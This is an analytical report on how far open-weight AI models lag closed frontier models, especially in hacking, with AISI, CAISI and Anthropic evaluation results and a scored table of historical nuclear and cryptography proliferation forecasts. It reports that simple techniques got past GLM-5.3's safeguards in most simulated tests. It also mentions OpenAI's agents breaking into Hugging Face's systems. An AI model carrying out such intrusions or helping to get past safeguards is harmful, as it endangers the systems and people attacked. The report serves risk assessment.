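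Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model's weights. It took cyberattack material out of the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). That doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but the previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the move as a response to growing fears of AI-powered attacks.

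Removing training data may work better against other dangers. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of a model's training data without noticeably harming its general abilities. The model still lacked this knowledge after they trained it on up to 300 million tokens of such text. A developer can leave out knowledge about pathogens because it is a fairly separate subject, but hacking draws on the same understanding of software that makes a model the good programmer Moonshot's customers want.

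## How long leading AI models have stayed ahead

A company that withholds a dangerous model, or publishes its weights two weeks late, gains only as much time as other developers need to catch up. For open-weight models, this time is the lag between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about two months to ten, partly because people measure it in different ways.

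### How to compute a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis builds from many benchmarks. He measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days between when the first closed model with at least the same score became publicly available and when the open-weight model's weights became public.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi, so the lag behind closed models had grown to 93 days. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

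Moonshot took 64 days to catch up with a particular rival, whereas the 93-day figure is how old the abilities of the best downloadable model were on a given day. That age grows daily until someone publishes a better downloadable model. If a downloadable model comes out *L* days behind and the next improvement follows *T* days later, its average lag until then is *L* + *T*/2. For example, a 64-day lag at release and a 100-day wait give an average of 114 days.

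The lag also depends on which release date is used. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the weights, so counting from the announcement shortens the lag by two weeks. Raschka counts from the publication of the weights, which is the more relevant date for anyone worried about private copies.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
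| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

Ergo was the best American open-weight model when it came out, but the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was already about three months ahead. An American agency that refuses to run Chinese models therefore has to wait about six months for abilities that others can download after about three months.

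### Why the estimates disagree

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it put the average for the first five months of that year at four months. Both figures come from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. But the first study measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score, and the second measured, for each day, how long ago the leading models had reached the best open-weight model's level. Because the methods differ, the half-month difference is weak evidence that the lag grew.

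Epoch AI also counts a near tie as catching up, because the scores are noisy. In the May study, an open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The measured lag can depend heavily on whether small score differences count. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). Under the strict rule, which counts any lower score as behind, it was five months behind at release. If the two-point gap is noise, it had caught up with Gemini 3 Pro and the lag was shorter. Llama 3.1 405B is a more extreme case, since Raschka puts it 71 days behind, while Epoch AI rated it level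 with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, probably because their developers tune models to the public questions or fail to remove them from the training data. Some of the extra lag on private tests may be an artefact. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which sometimes slightly reduces the models' performance. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have raised the closed models' scores.

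These lags can be measured only after an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI, for instance, counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, and an average of closed gaps could not have included that lag any earlier. The capability levels that open-weight models have not yet reached are likely to include the hardest ones, so the average past lag may underestimate how long today's best model will stay ahead.

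Unreleased models make the lag look shorter than it is. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results. If a company finishes a model in January and sells it in June, the published lag starts in June. To estimate when a criminal group will get what the best laboratories have, the lag should be measured from January, but to estimate how long defenders have to prepare, it should be measured from when they first get access.

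The lag depends even more on the skill tested. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, computed it separately for 18 benchmarks. In coding, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to a month or two, while on most of the other benchmarks the lag had grown moderately. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months.

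AISI's 2026 comparison of models' hacking skills included 70 short tasks, with five attempts per model at each. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has trouble keeping track of a long task. In 2025, AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

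*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6. So GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Kimi K3, released a month later, was further behind in hacking than in general ability. Raschka's index has it 95 days behind, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far below the best closed models at hacking. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so a developer who distils Claude's answers doesn't pick up that skill.

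A lag in months is also a poor guide to what a patient user can do. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research, covering 291 tasks, which found that the length of hacking task models could manage had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models trailed by the same 5.7 months, so they could manage tasks about half as long. But GPT-5.3-Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million, a gain equal to about ten months of progress at the measured rate. If open-weight models gain as much from a larger token budget, their users could make up the whole lag by using more tokens, and these models tend to be cheaper to run.

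| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general index, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | private tests only | 8 to 10 months |
| Dborin, June 2026 | average of 18 benchmarks | just under 5 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and hacking | about 6 and 4 months |
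| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

### Aschenbrenner's forecast that the gap would widen

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the gap between open and closed models would widen. Developers had been publishing their best methods, so newcomers could copy them. The leading companies were now keeping new algorithms secret, so he expected open-source developers to find it much harder to compete.

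Aschenbrenner gave no date and no size for the gap, so his forecast has no duration ratio, but its direction can be checked. The first big test went against his reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the method behind its first reasoning model, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched the model 130 days later with R1. The evidence since then has been mixed. Epoch AI's index put the gap at about 7 points in its first study and 8 in its second, a difference well within the margin of error. Raschka's lag for the leading open-weight model was 71 days a few weeks after Aschenbrenner's essay and 64 days in November 2026. The gap has widened since R1 on private benchmarks, which gives Aschenbrenner some support, and on public ones too.

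The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. The best models have improved nearly twice as fast on Epoch AI's index since reasoning models arrived, so a four-month lag now means a gap of nearly twice as many points as before.

Aschenbrenner was closer to the truth about American developers. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they fit Meta's retreat from open releases. Chinese companies took Meta's place, which is why the overall gap has stayed about the same. Secrecy does not seem to have made the gap much wider yet, measured in months, but nobody can call the forecast wrong while it has no end date.

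### The trend line that reached zero

In June 2026 a chart circulated on Twitter showing how far open-source models lagged behind the frontier on Artificial Analysis's main index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the data, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. In his title, he predicted that a frontier open-source model would come out on that day.

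Dborin then gave reasons to doubt it. The average lag across his 18 benchmarks was almost flat at just under five months. Open-weight models had caught up on the main index mostly because of coding, where their lag had shrunk by more than a year. A lag of a month or two could not shrink that much again, so there was good reason to expect the decline to slow.

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka used a different index from the same firm, designed for comparing models over long periods, so this is only a rough test of the trend line. But a model 31 points below the leader is clearly not at the frontier. The trend line was wrong by about three months and the flat average by nearly two. At its release in November, however, Kimi was only 64 days behind, closer to the trend line's forecast of zero than to the flat average of five months.

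The trend line, treated as a spread forecast, implied that closed models would lead for six more months. Those six months have passed and closed models are still ahead, so the duration ratio is now at most 1 and will fall until an open-weight model catches up. The forecast will still count as about right if that happens before about March 2027, and as "later than forecast" if it happens after.

### Matching Claude Mythos Preview

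Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as the first model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish without help. Forecasts that month of how long rivals would take to match it ranged from roughly six to 18 months. In May Anthropic published a post with test results for the model. According to a Chinese summary of the post, jixiaxue 知识库's *衡量大语言模型开发漏洞利用的能力* (2026), Anthropic forecast that models of this class would be widely available in 6 to 12 months.

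A match could mean that another laboratory has built an equally good closed model, which its developer could still monitor, or that someone has published the weights of such a model. It could also mean that criminals have used one to do damage. "Widely available" seems closest to published weights, while "rivals" could mean OpenAI alone. Checking the forecasts also requires a test of whether two models are equally good, and the available tests produce different results.

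#### Rival laboratories

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. A week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI reported that the model had completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, the only earlier model to complete it, had succeeded in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, that difference is too small to separate the two models. By this standard, a rival matched Mythos Preview in less than a month, and the duration ratio is above 6 even for the shortest forecast.

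Mythos Preview was still far ahead at building exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser to measure how far a model gets towards taking control of the program. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview took full control using 21 of them. Only one other model had done so with any, succeeding on two with the help of its developer's private software.

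Anthropic's model was also improving. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that, about a month after the launch, a newer version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Epoch AI describes the later Mythos 5 as a modest further improvement on hacking benchmarks. By late July the best closed American models averaged 20 of 41 on the Chrome flaws, according to UK AISI and CAISI. That is almost exactly Mythos Preview's result, but the average may include Anthropic's newer models, so it is weak evidence about its rivals.

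The forecasts were therefore much too long for attacks on a simulated network, and probably too long for building exploits.

#### Open-weight models

In July AISI warned that its measured lag of four to seven months could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Within weeks, the open-weight model Kimi K3 had partly done so. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best closed models, and did not take full control in any of the 41 Chrome cases. The joint assessment concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human guidance if someone gave it a way in. It also noted that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

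GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's test it produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would often produce a difference of six. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They cite a CAISI assessment of 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

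Other results put GLM-5.3 further back. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws, Z.ai reported 105 successes for GLM-5.3 within two hours. The summary of Anthropic's May post gives 157 for Mythos Preview under the same time limit, and 15 for Opus 4.6 from February. If the two companies counted successes in the same way, GLM-5.3 succeeded two-thirds as often as Mythos Preview and seven times as often as Opus 4.6, the best Claude model just before Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. It completed three of them at least once, which was Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model but still behind the leaders.

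Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking. Counting back from the estimate gives mid-March or mid-April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights gives February or a little earlier, before the announcement. So the estimate is consistent with GLM-5.3 matching Mythos Preview only if the lag is counted from the date of the estimate.

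Both Anthropic and Z.ai had reasons to emphasise GLM-5.3's strength. Anthropic sells a competing closed model and had argued that such abilities would spread, while Z.ai wanted developers to see its model as a challenge to Mythos. But Baptista and Chen reported at the launch that, on Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored well below the newer Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws (54.4 against 78.0) and about the same at finding them (84.5 against 83.8). UK AISI and CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on ExploitBench, the same as Z.ai's figure for that model, which is some reason to trust the company's other numbers.

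The table starts the clock at the April announcement and tests the full range of 6 to 18 months.

| What counts as a match | First match | Time taken | Duration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's closed model completes the 32-step attack about as often | GPT-5.5 | under 1 month | above 6 |
| An open-weight model completes the 32-step attack at least once | Kimi K3 | about 3.6 months | 1.6 to 4.9 |
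| An open-weight model does about as well in Anthropic's exploit test | GLM-5.3 | about 4.7 months | 1.3 to 3.8 |
| An open-weight model does as well on ExploitGym | none known | over 8 months so far | at most 0.8 to 2.3 |

The best reading is that open-weight models caught up sooner than forecasts of 12 or 18 months predicted, and about when a six-month forecast did. Anthropic's May forecast was slightly less accurate, with a ratio of 1.9 to 3.8, because GLM-5.3's weights came out only three months later. If a match has to hold on every test, the forecasts are still unresolved, although the six-month estimate has already passed.

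Anthropic has released a better model since Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model that reaches Mythos Preview's level has not caught up with the company. But defenders had to fix the flaws Mythos Preview could exploit before anyone else could find them. Fasano and colleagues write that the trusted organisations with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Those organisations had less than five months before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

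#### Actual users

When GLM-5.3 came out in August, Lambert called it another step towards "the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities", in a post quoted by traeai. In October he objected to the alarm, arguing that little serious misuse had followed. Sceptics had already made a similar point about closed models. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch.

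Lambert's observation is about what people did with the models, so it doesn't contradict the measurements of what the models can do. It also came early, in October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only a month or two. Small groups could have built a machine to break DES years before one of them did.

Serious misuse of a private copy is also harder to see. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, mentions two Anthropic reports, one on criminals who used its models for hacking and one on a spying campaign that relied on AI. Anthropic could write them because it can see what its customers do. Nobody can monitor GLM-5.3 that way on a rented machine, so investigators would have to work out which model an attacker had used from the damage alone. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open-weight models matter more to criminals than the best closed ones do.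 He writes that most criminal groups are not held back by any single difficult task, but could gain a great deal from an agent that helps them with many ordinary ones in private.

If Saxe is right, models were already useful enough to criminals in June, and the level of Mythos Preview was never the important threshold for them. The lack of visible damage would then be more reassuring, because criminals would have had useful models for longer than Lambert's critics might assume. It would also be less clear which forecast to score.

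Criminals also have less access to leading models than the researchers who compare those models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. How far GLM-5.3 is behind Mythos 5 doesn't matter to someone who could never register, because an open-weight model may be the best they can get. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and a licence that allows almost any use. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 160 gigabytes, which fits on part of a rented machine. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

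Defenders can download the weights too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do.

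Papadatos's point is about how quickly each side can act, which neither the lag nor any benchmark measures. Nobody can judge whether the forecasts were right about actual users until investigators can tie attacks to particular models or victims report many more attacks. The researchers who built the Firefox exploits with GLM-5.3 have shown that a small team with expertise can do it, but the forecasts were meant to warn about criminals.

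## The record of past forecasts, counted and compared

Thirty-one forecasts, from 1944 to the latest ones about Claude Mythos Preview, have claims and outcomes clear enough to judge. Fourteen are concentration forecasts and 17 are spread forecasts. Some forecasts could fit either category. For example, "the Soviet Union will need six years" describes both how long a monopoly will last and when it will end. The table lists a forecast like that as a spread forecast if the forecaster was arguing that the monopoly would be short.

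If a forecaster gave a range, the verdict is based on its midpoint. A forecast with no end date gets the verdict "sooner" if the exclusivity has ended and "held so far" if it hasn't. "Materials" includes factories and practised skill.

| Forecaster and year | Capability | Kind | Claim | Barrier | Forecast | Actual | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 1945 | Soviet plutonium plant | concentration | create | materials | 4 to 5 years | 4.2 years at most | at least 0.9 to 1.2 | about right |
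| Groves to the House, 1945 | Soviet bomb | concentration | create | materials | 5 to 20 years | 3.9 years | 1.3 to 5.1 | sooner |
| Groves to the Senate, 1945 | Soviet bomb | concentration | create | materials | 15 to 20 years | 3.75 years | 4.0 to 5.3 | sooner |
| CIA, 1948 | Soviet bomb | concentration | create | materials | 1.8 to 4.8 years | 0.9 years | 1.9 to 5.1 | sooner |
| Compton, 1948 | Soviet bomb | concentration | create | materials | at least 4 years | 0.7 to 1.7 years | at least 2.4 | sooner |
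| US intelligence, 1957 | Chinese bomb | concentration | create | materials | over 10 years | 7 years | above 1.4 | sooner |
| Quester, 1973 | bombs in most countries | concentration | create | materials | no end date | 53 years so far | none | held so far |
| Dunn, 1982 | bombs in many more countries | concentration | create | materials | no end date | 44 years so far | none | held so far |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 | nuclear attack, probably by terrorists | concentration | use | materials | probably over 10 years | 21 years so far | none | held so far |
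| Gilli and Gilli, 2016 | large armed drones | concentration | create | materials | no end date | 10 years so far | none | held so far |
| Hartree, 1950 | a computer outside three British sites | concentration | hold | computing price | for good | about 1 year | none | sooner |
| Workshop participant, 1976 | DES-breaking machine | concentration | create | computing price | for good | 22 years | none | sooner |
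| Altman, 2023 | three engineers with $10 million rival OpenAI | concentration | create | training cost | no end date | 3.5 years so far | none | held so far |
| Meta, 2023 | LLaMA weights outside approved research | concentration | hold | secrecy | no end date | 1 week | none | sooner |
| Bush and Conant, 1944 | Soviet bomb | spread | create | materials | 3 to 4 years | 4.9 years | 0.6 to 0.8 | about right |
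| Franck and colleagues, 1945 | Soviet bomb | spread | create | materials | 3 to 4 years | 4.1 years | 0.7 to 1.0 | about right |
| Szilard, 1945 | Soviet bomb | spread | create | materials | 6 years | 3.9 years | 1.6 | sooner |
| Bethe and Seitz, 1946 | Soviet bomb | spread | create | materials | 5 years | about 3.3 years | about 1.5 | about right |
| US intelligence, 1960 | Chinese bomb | spread | create | materials | 2 to 4 years | 4 years | 0.5 to 1.0 | about right |
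| Kennedy, 1963 | ten nuclear powers | spread | create | materials | 7 years | over 43 years | 0.2 | later |
| McNamara, 1963 | eight more nuclear powers | spread | create | materials | 10 years | 63 years so far | under 0.2 | later |
| US intelligence, 1963 | Indian bomb | spread | create | materials | 4 to 5 years | 11 years | 0.4 to 0.5 | later |
| US intelligence, 1966 | Indian bomb | spread | create | materials | 1 year | 8 years | 0.1 | later |
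| Beaton, 1966 | 32 nuclear powers | spread | create | materials | 29 years | 60 years so far | under 0.5 | later |
| Allison, 2004 | terrorist nuclear attack | spread | use | materials | 10 years | 22 years so far | under 0.5 | later |
| US commission, 2008 | terrorist attack, most likely biological | spread | use | materials | 5 years | 18 years so far | under 0.3 | later |
| McDonald, 1976 | $1 million machine that breaks DES in a month | spread | create | computing price | 8 years | 8 to 10 years | 0.8 to 1.0 | about right |
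| Diffie and Hellman, 1977 | $200,000 DES machine | spread | create | computing price | 10 years | 21 years | 0.5 | later |
| Jueneman, 1981 | $500,000 machine that breaks DES in an hour | spread | create | computing price | 4 years | 16 years | 0.25 | later |
| Various, April 2026 | open-weight match for Mythos Preview | spread | hold | training cost | 6 to 18 months | 4.7 months | 1.3 to 3.8 | sooner |
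| Anthropic, May 2026 | open-weight match for Mythos Preview | spread | hold | training cost | 6 to 12 months | about 3 months | 1.9 to 3.8 | sooner |

### The counts

| Group | Sooner | About right | Later or not at all | Held so far | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing price | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Materials, factories and skill | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 22 |
| Training cost | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
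| Usage cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secrecy or law | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claim: create | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 24 |
| Claim: use | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Claim: hold a copy | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All forecasts | 11 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 31 |

Among both concentration and spread forecasts, a little more than half were wrong in the direction the forecaster leaned. Eight of the 14 forecasts that a capability would stay concentrated failed because it spread sooner, and nine of the 17 forecasts that a capability would spread failed because it spread later than forecast or not at all. Three more spread forecasts failed because the capability spread even sooner than forecast.

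All four forecasts about who would hold a copy or own a machine predicted a slower spread than occurred. Two of them are about the same AI model, so the four cover only three events. The three forecasts about use all concern terrorist attacks, which makes them a poor guide to who will be able to rent a computer or pay for an AI service. Nobody made a scorable forecast about usage cost.

### Did the barrier make a difference?

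One would expect forecasts that a capability would stay with large institutions to do worst where the only barrier was a falling price or a file that could be copied. Forecasts that a capability would spread should do worst where the task needs scarce materials or practised skill.

Both differences go the expected way, but chance could easily explain either one. Three of the four concentration forecasts that relied on computing prices, training cost or secrecy failed, compared with five of the ten that relied on materials. Seven of the 12 spread forecasts about materials were too early, compared with two of the other five. If the eight failures were scattered at random among the 14 concentration forecasts, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 40 percent of the time. The same calculation for the spread forecasts gives about 44 percent.

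The concentration forecasts with the largest measured errors go against the pattern. Groves, Compton and the CIA expected a lack of uranium, factories and engineering skill to hold the Soviets back, and the ratios for their forecasts are as high as 5.3. Diffie, Hellman and Jueneman made the opposite error, expecting the price of breaking DES to fall to a given level much sooner than it did.

The accuracy of the 22 materials forecasts varies much more with who was seeking the capability than with the barrier. Eleven are about the Soviet Union or China, whose governments were committed to building a bomb, and all 11 were about right or predicted too late a date. The other 11 are about India, the number of nuclear states, terrorists, and large armed drones. In each case, the capability came later than the pessimists forecast or still hasn't arrived.

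A clean split is easy to find once the results are known, and a government's success is part of the evidence that it was determined. Determination is also not enough, since Aum Shinrikyo was determined to make a biological weapon and failed. The split suggests where to look, but it would need testing on other cases.

### How far the result depends on the choices

#### Cases without a verdict

The table leaves out the best-known failures because they lack a traceable quotation, a date or a stated capability. A more generous scorer might count five of them as failed forecasts of concentration: the Watson and Olsen quotations, the supercomputer limits, the encryption export rules and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. All five relied on price, training cost, secrecy or law, so the failures in that group would rise from three of four to eight of nine. Adding Oppenheimer's 1948 remark that the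 Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come" would bring the failures among forecasts that relied on materials to six of 11. With these additions, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. The expected pattern therefore looks strongest when the count includes these poorly documented cases.

Stricter scoring would exclude every concentration forecast that gave no period of years. That would leave only seven, all about nuclear weapons or the plants that make their explosive material, making it impossible to compare the barriers.

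#### The class of actor

Thirteen of the 31 forecasts are about one named state getting the bomb, and five more are about how many states will have it. None of these 18 is evidence about small actors. The other 13 include individuals, small teams, start-ups, terrorists or armed groups among those who might get the capability.

The pattern is clearer in this smaller set. Three of the four concentration forecasts that relied on price, training cost or secrecy failed, and neither of the two that relied on materials or skill did. Both spread forecasts about materials were too early, compared with two of the other five. But six concentration forecasts are far too few to establish anything, and judging one case differently can change the counts. For example, the 1976 workshop's forecast of no DES machine before 1990 has no verdict because nobody outside the NSA knows what the agency had built.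 If the question is when a small actor had one, the forecast held, and the failure rate for forecasts that relied on price, training cost or secrecy falls to three of five.

#### Rival large institutions

The table counts a rival state's bomb as ending exclusivity, because that was what Groves and his contemporaries were forecasting. A reader who cares only about small actors would not count the Soviet test, since it did not give them the bomb. On that view, five of the eight failed concentration forecasts drop out of the count, leaving three failures and five forecasts that have held.

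The choice of what counts as a match also matters for AI. The April 2026 forecasts for Mythos Preview would have a ratio above 6 if OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 counted as one.

#### What counts as having the capability

McDonald's forecast counts as about right only because someone published a suitable design in the mid-1980s. Nobody is known to have built a DES machine until 1998. Measured against that date, his ratio is below 0.4 and he was too early, like Diffie and Hellman. Gilli and Gilli's forecast about drones has held for large aircraft, but it failed within months for short-range attacks with shop-bought quadcopters.

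#### What the sample cannot show

The 31 forecasts cover only about 11 separate outcomes, and nine of the forecasts depend on the date of one Soviet test. If the Soviets had tested six years later than they did, Groves's October 1945 estimate would have been about right, and the estimates by Franck, Szilard, Bethe and Seitz would have been too early.

Recent AI cases lean the other way, because a scorer can so far judge only short dated forecasts and longer ones that have already failed. These are bound to be mostly cases where things happened quickly. People also remember old forecasts unevenly, and the nuclear ones are numerous partly because historians have searched the archives for them. The table therefore can't show how often experts are wrong in general, and the differences between barriers are too small to use as odds.

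### What larger studies found

Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by collecting forecasts in bulk. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested how nine features of a forecast, such as its method, subject and time horizon, related to its accuracy. The work came out of a project for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the larger of the project's two rounds, in which analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. They judged 2,092 specific enough to assess and could check 1,055.

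Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference in accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. At horizons up to ten years, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts succeeded, compared with 14 percent beyond that (Kott and Perconti, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, 2018).

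Under this rule, a forecast that something will happen in *F* years succeeds if it takes between 0.7*F* and 1.3*F* years. If *A* is the actual time, the ratio *F*/*A* must be between 0.77 and 1.43, a slightly narrower band than "about right". Of the 23 forecasts in the table that gave a time for an event, 19 looked ten years ahead or less, going by the middle of each range. Only three of those 19 (Carpenter, Franck and McDonald), or 16 percent, pass, and none of the four longer forecasts does.

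That is less than half the success rate in the Pentagon's sample. Some of the shortfall may be chance, but the most likely explanation is that people preserve and retell forecasts that went wrong. The errors are similarly balanced, however, since Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and the table has 11 forecasts that were too late and nine that were too early.

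They also found that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when. The spread forecasts fit this finding, as 13 of the 17 events eventually happened or became affordable, but only five did so at about the forecast time.

#### Military technology

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported much better results. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 that five authors, one of them a novelist, had made in the 1990s. Ten senior army scientists judged the statements, with four to ten rating each, and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, communications, computing and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti still put the accuracy at 76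 percent or better, depending on the definition.

Kott and Perconti's 0.76 and the Pentagon study's 14 percent for long-range forecasts measure different things. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by 2020, so one that arrived in 2005 counted as a success. They accepted a system that had passed its tests in any advanced country, even if no army had fielded it, because they wanted to separate technical progress from political decisions. They also removed caveats such as "if research succeeds" from the forecasts and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed.

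By Kott and Perconti's standard, the spread forecasts in the table do poorly. Five of the 17 events had happened by the forecaster's latest date, or six if McDonald's is included. Franck's outer limit of four years passed 23 days before the Soviet test. The main reason for the poor result is that most of these forecasts were about what governments and terrorists would do, which Kott and Perconti deliberately left out.

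Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half arrived by 2000, but about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct. He suggested that costs in those fields were already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters could see the trend. This supports using price trends, but it doesn't mean that computing forecasts about particular actors will be accurate, and only one of the three dated forecasts about DES was correct.

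#### Objections to such studies

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that he could learn little from these studies. Forecasters often use vague words, rarely say how confident they are, and seldom have a strong reason to be accurate. Without a simple method to compare against, nobody knows whether a correct forecast took skill or was easy. He commissioned a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which set out to check at least 400 long-range forecasts, but he found its results hard to learn from too.

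These objections apply to the table as well. Allison and the 2008 commission said only that an attack was more likely than not, so one failure doesn't refute either forecast. Someone who gives 51 percent to each of many events should expect nearly half of them not to happen.

In November 1945, a simple way to forecast the Soviet bomb was to assume it would take as long as the American one had, which was three and a half years. That guess has a ratio of 0.9, better than any estimate Groves or the CIA gave. The same method would have failed for China, which took nine years, and for most of the countries that started later.

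### Do experts underestimate falling costs?

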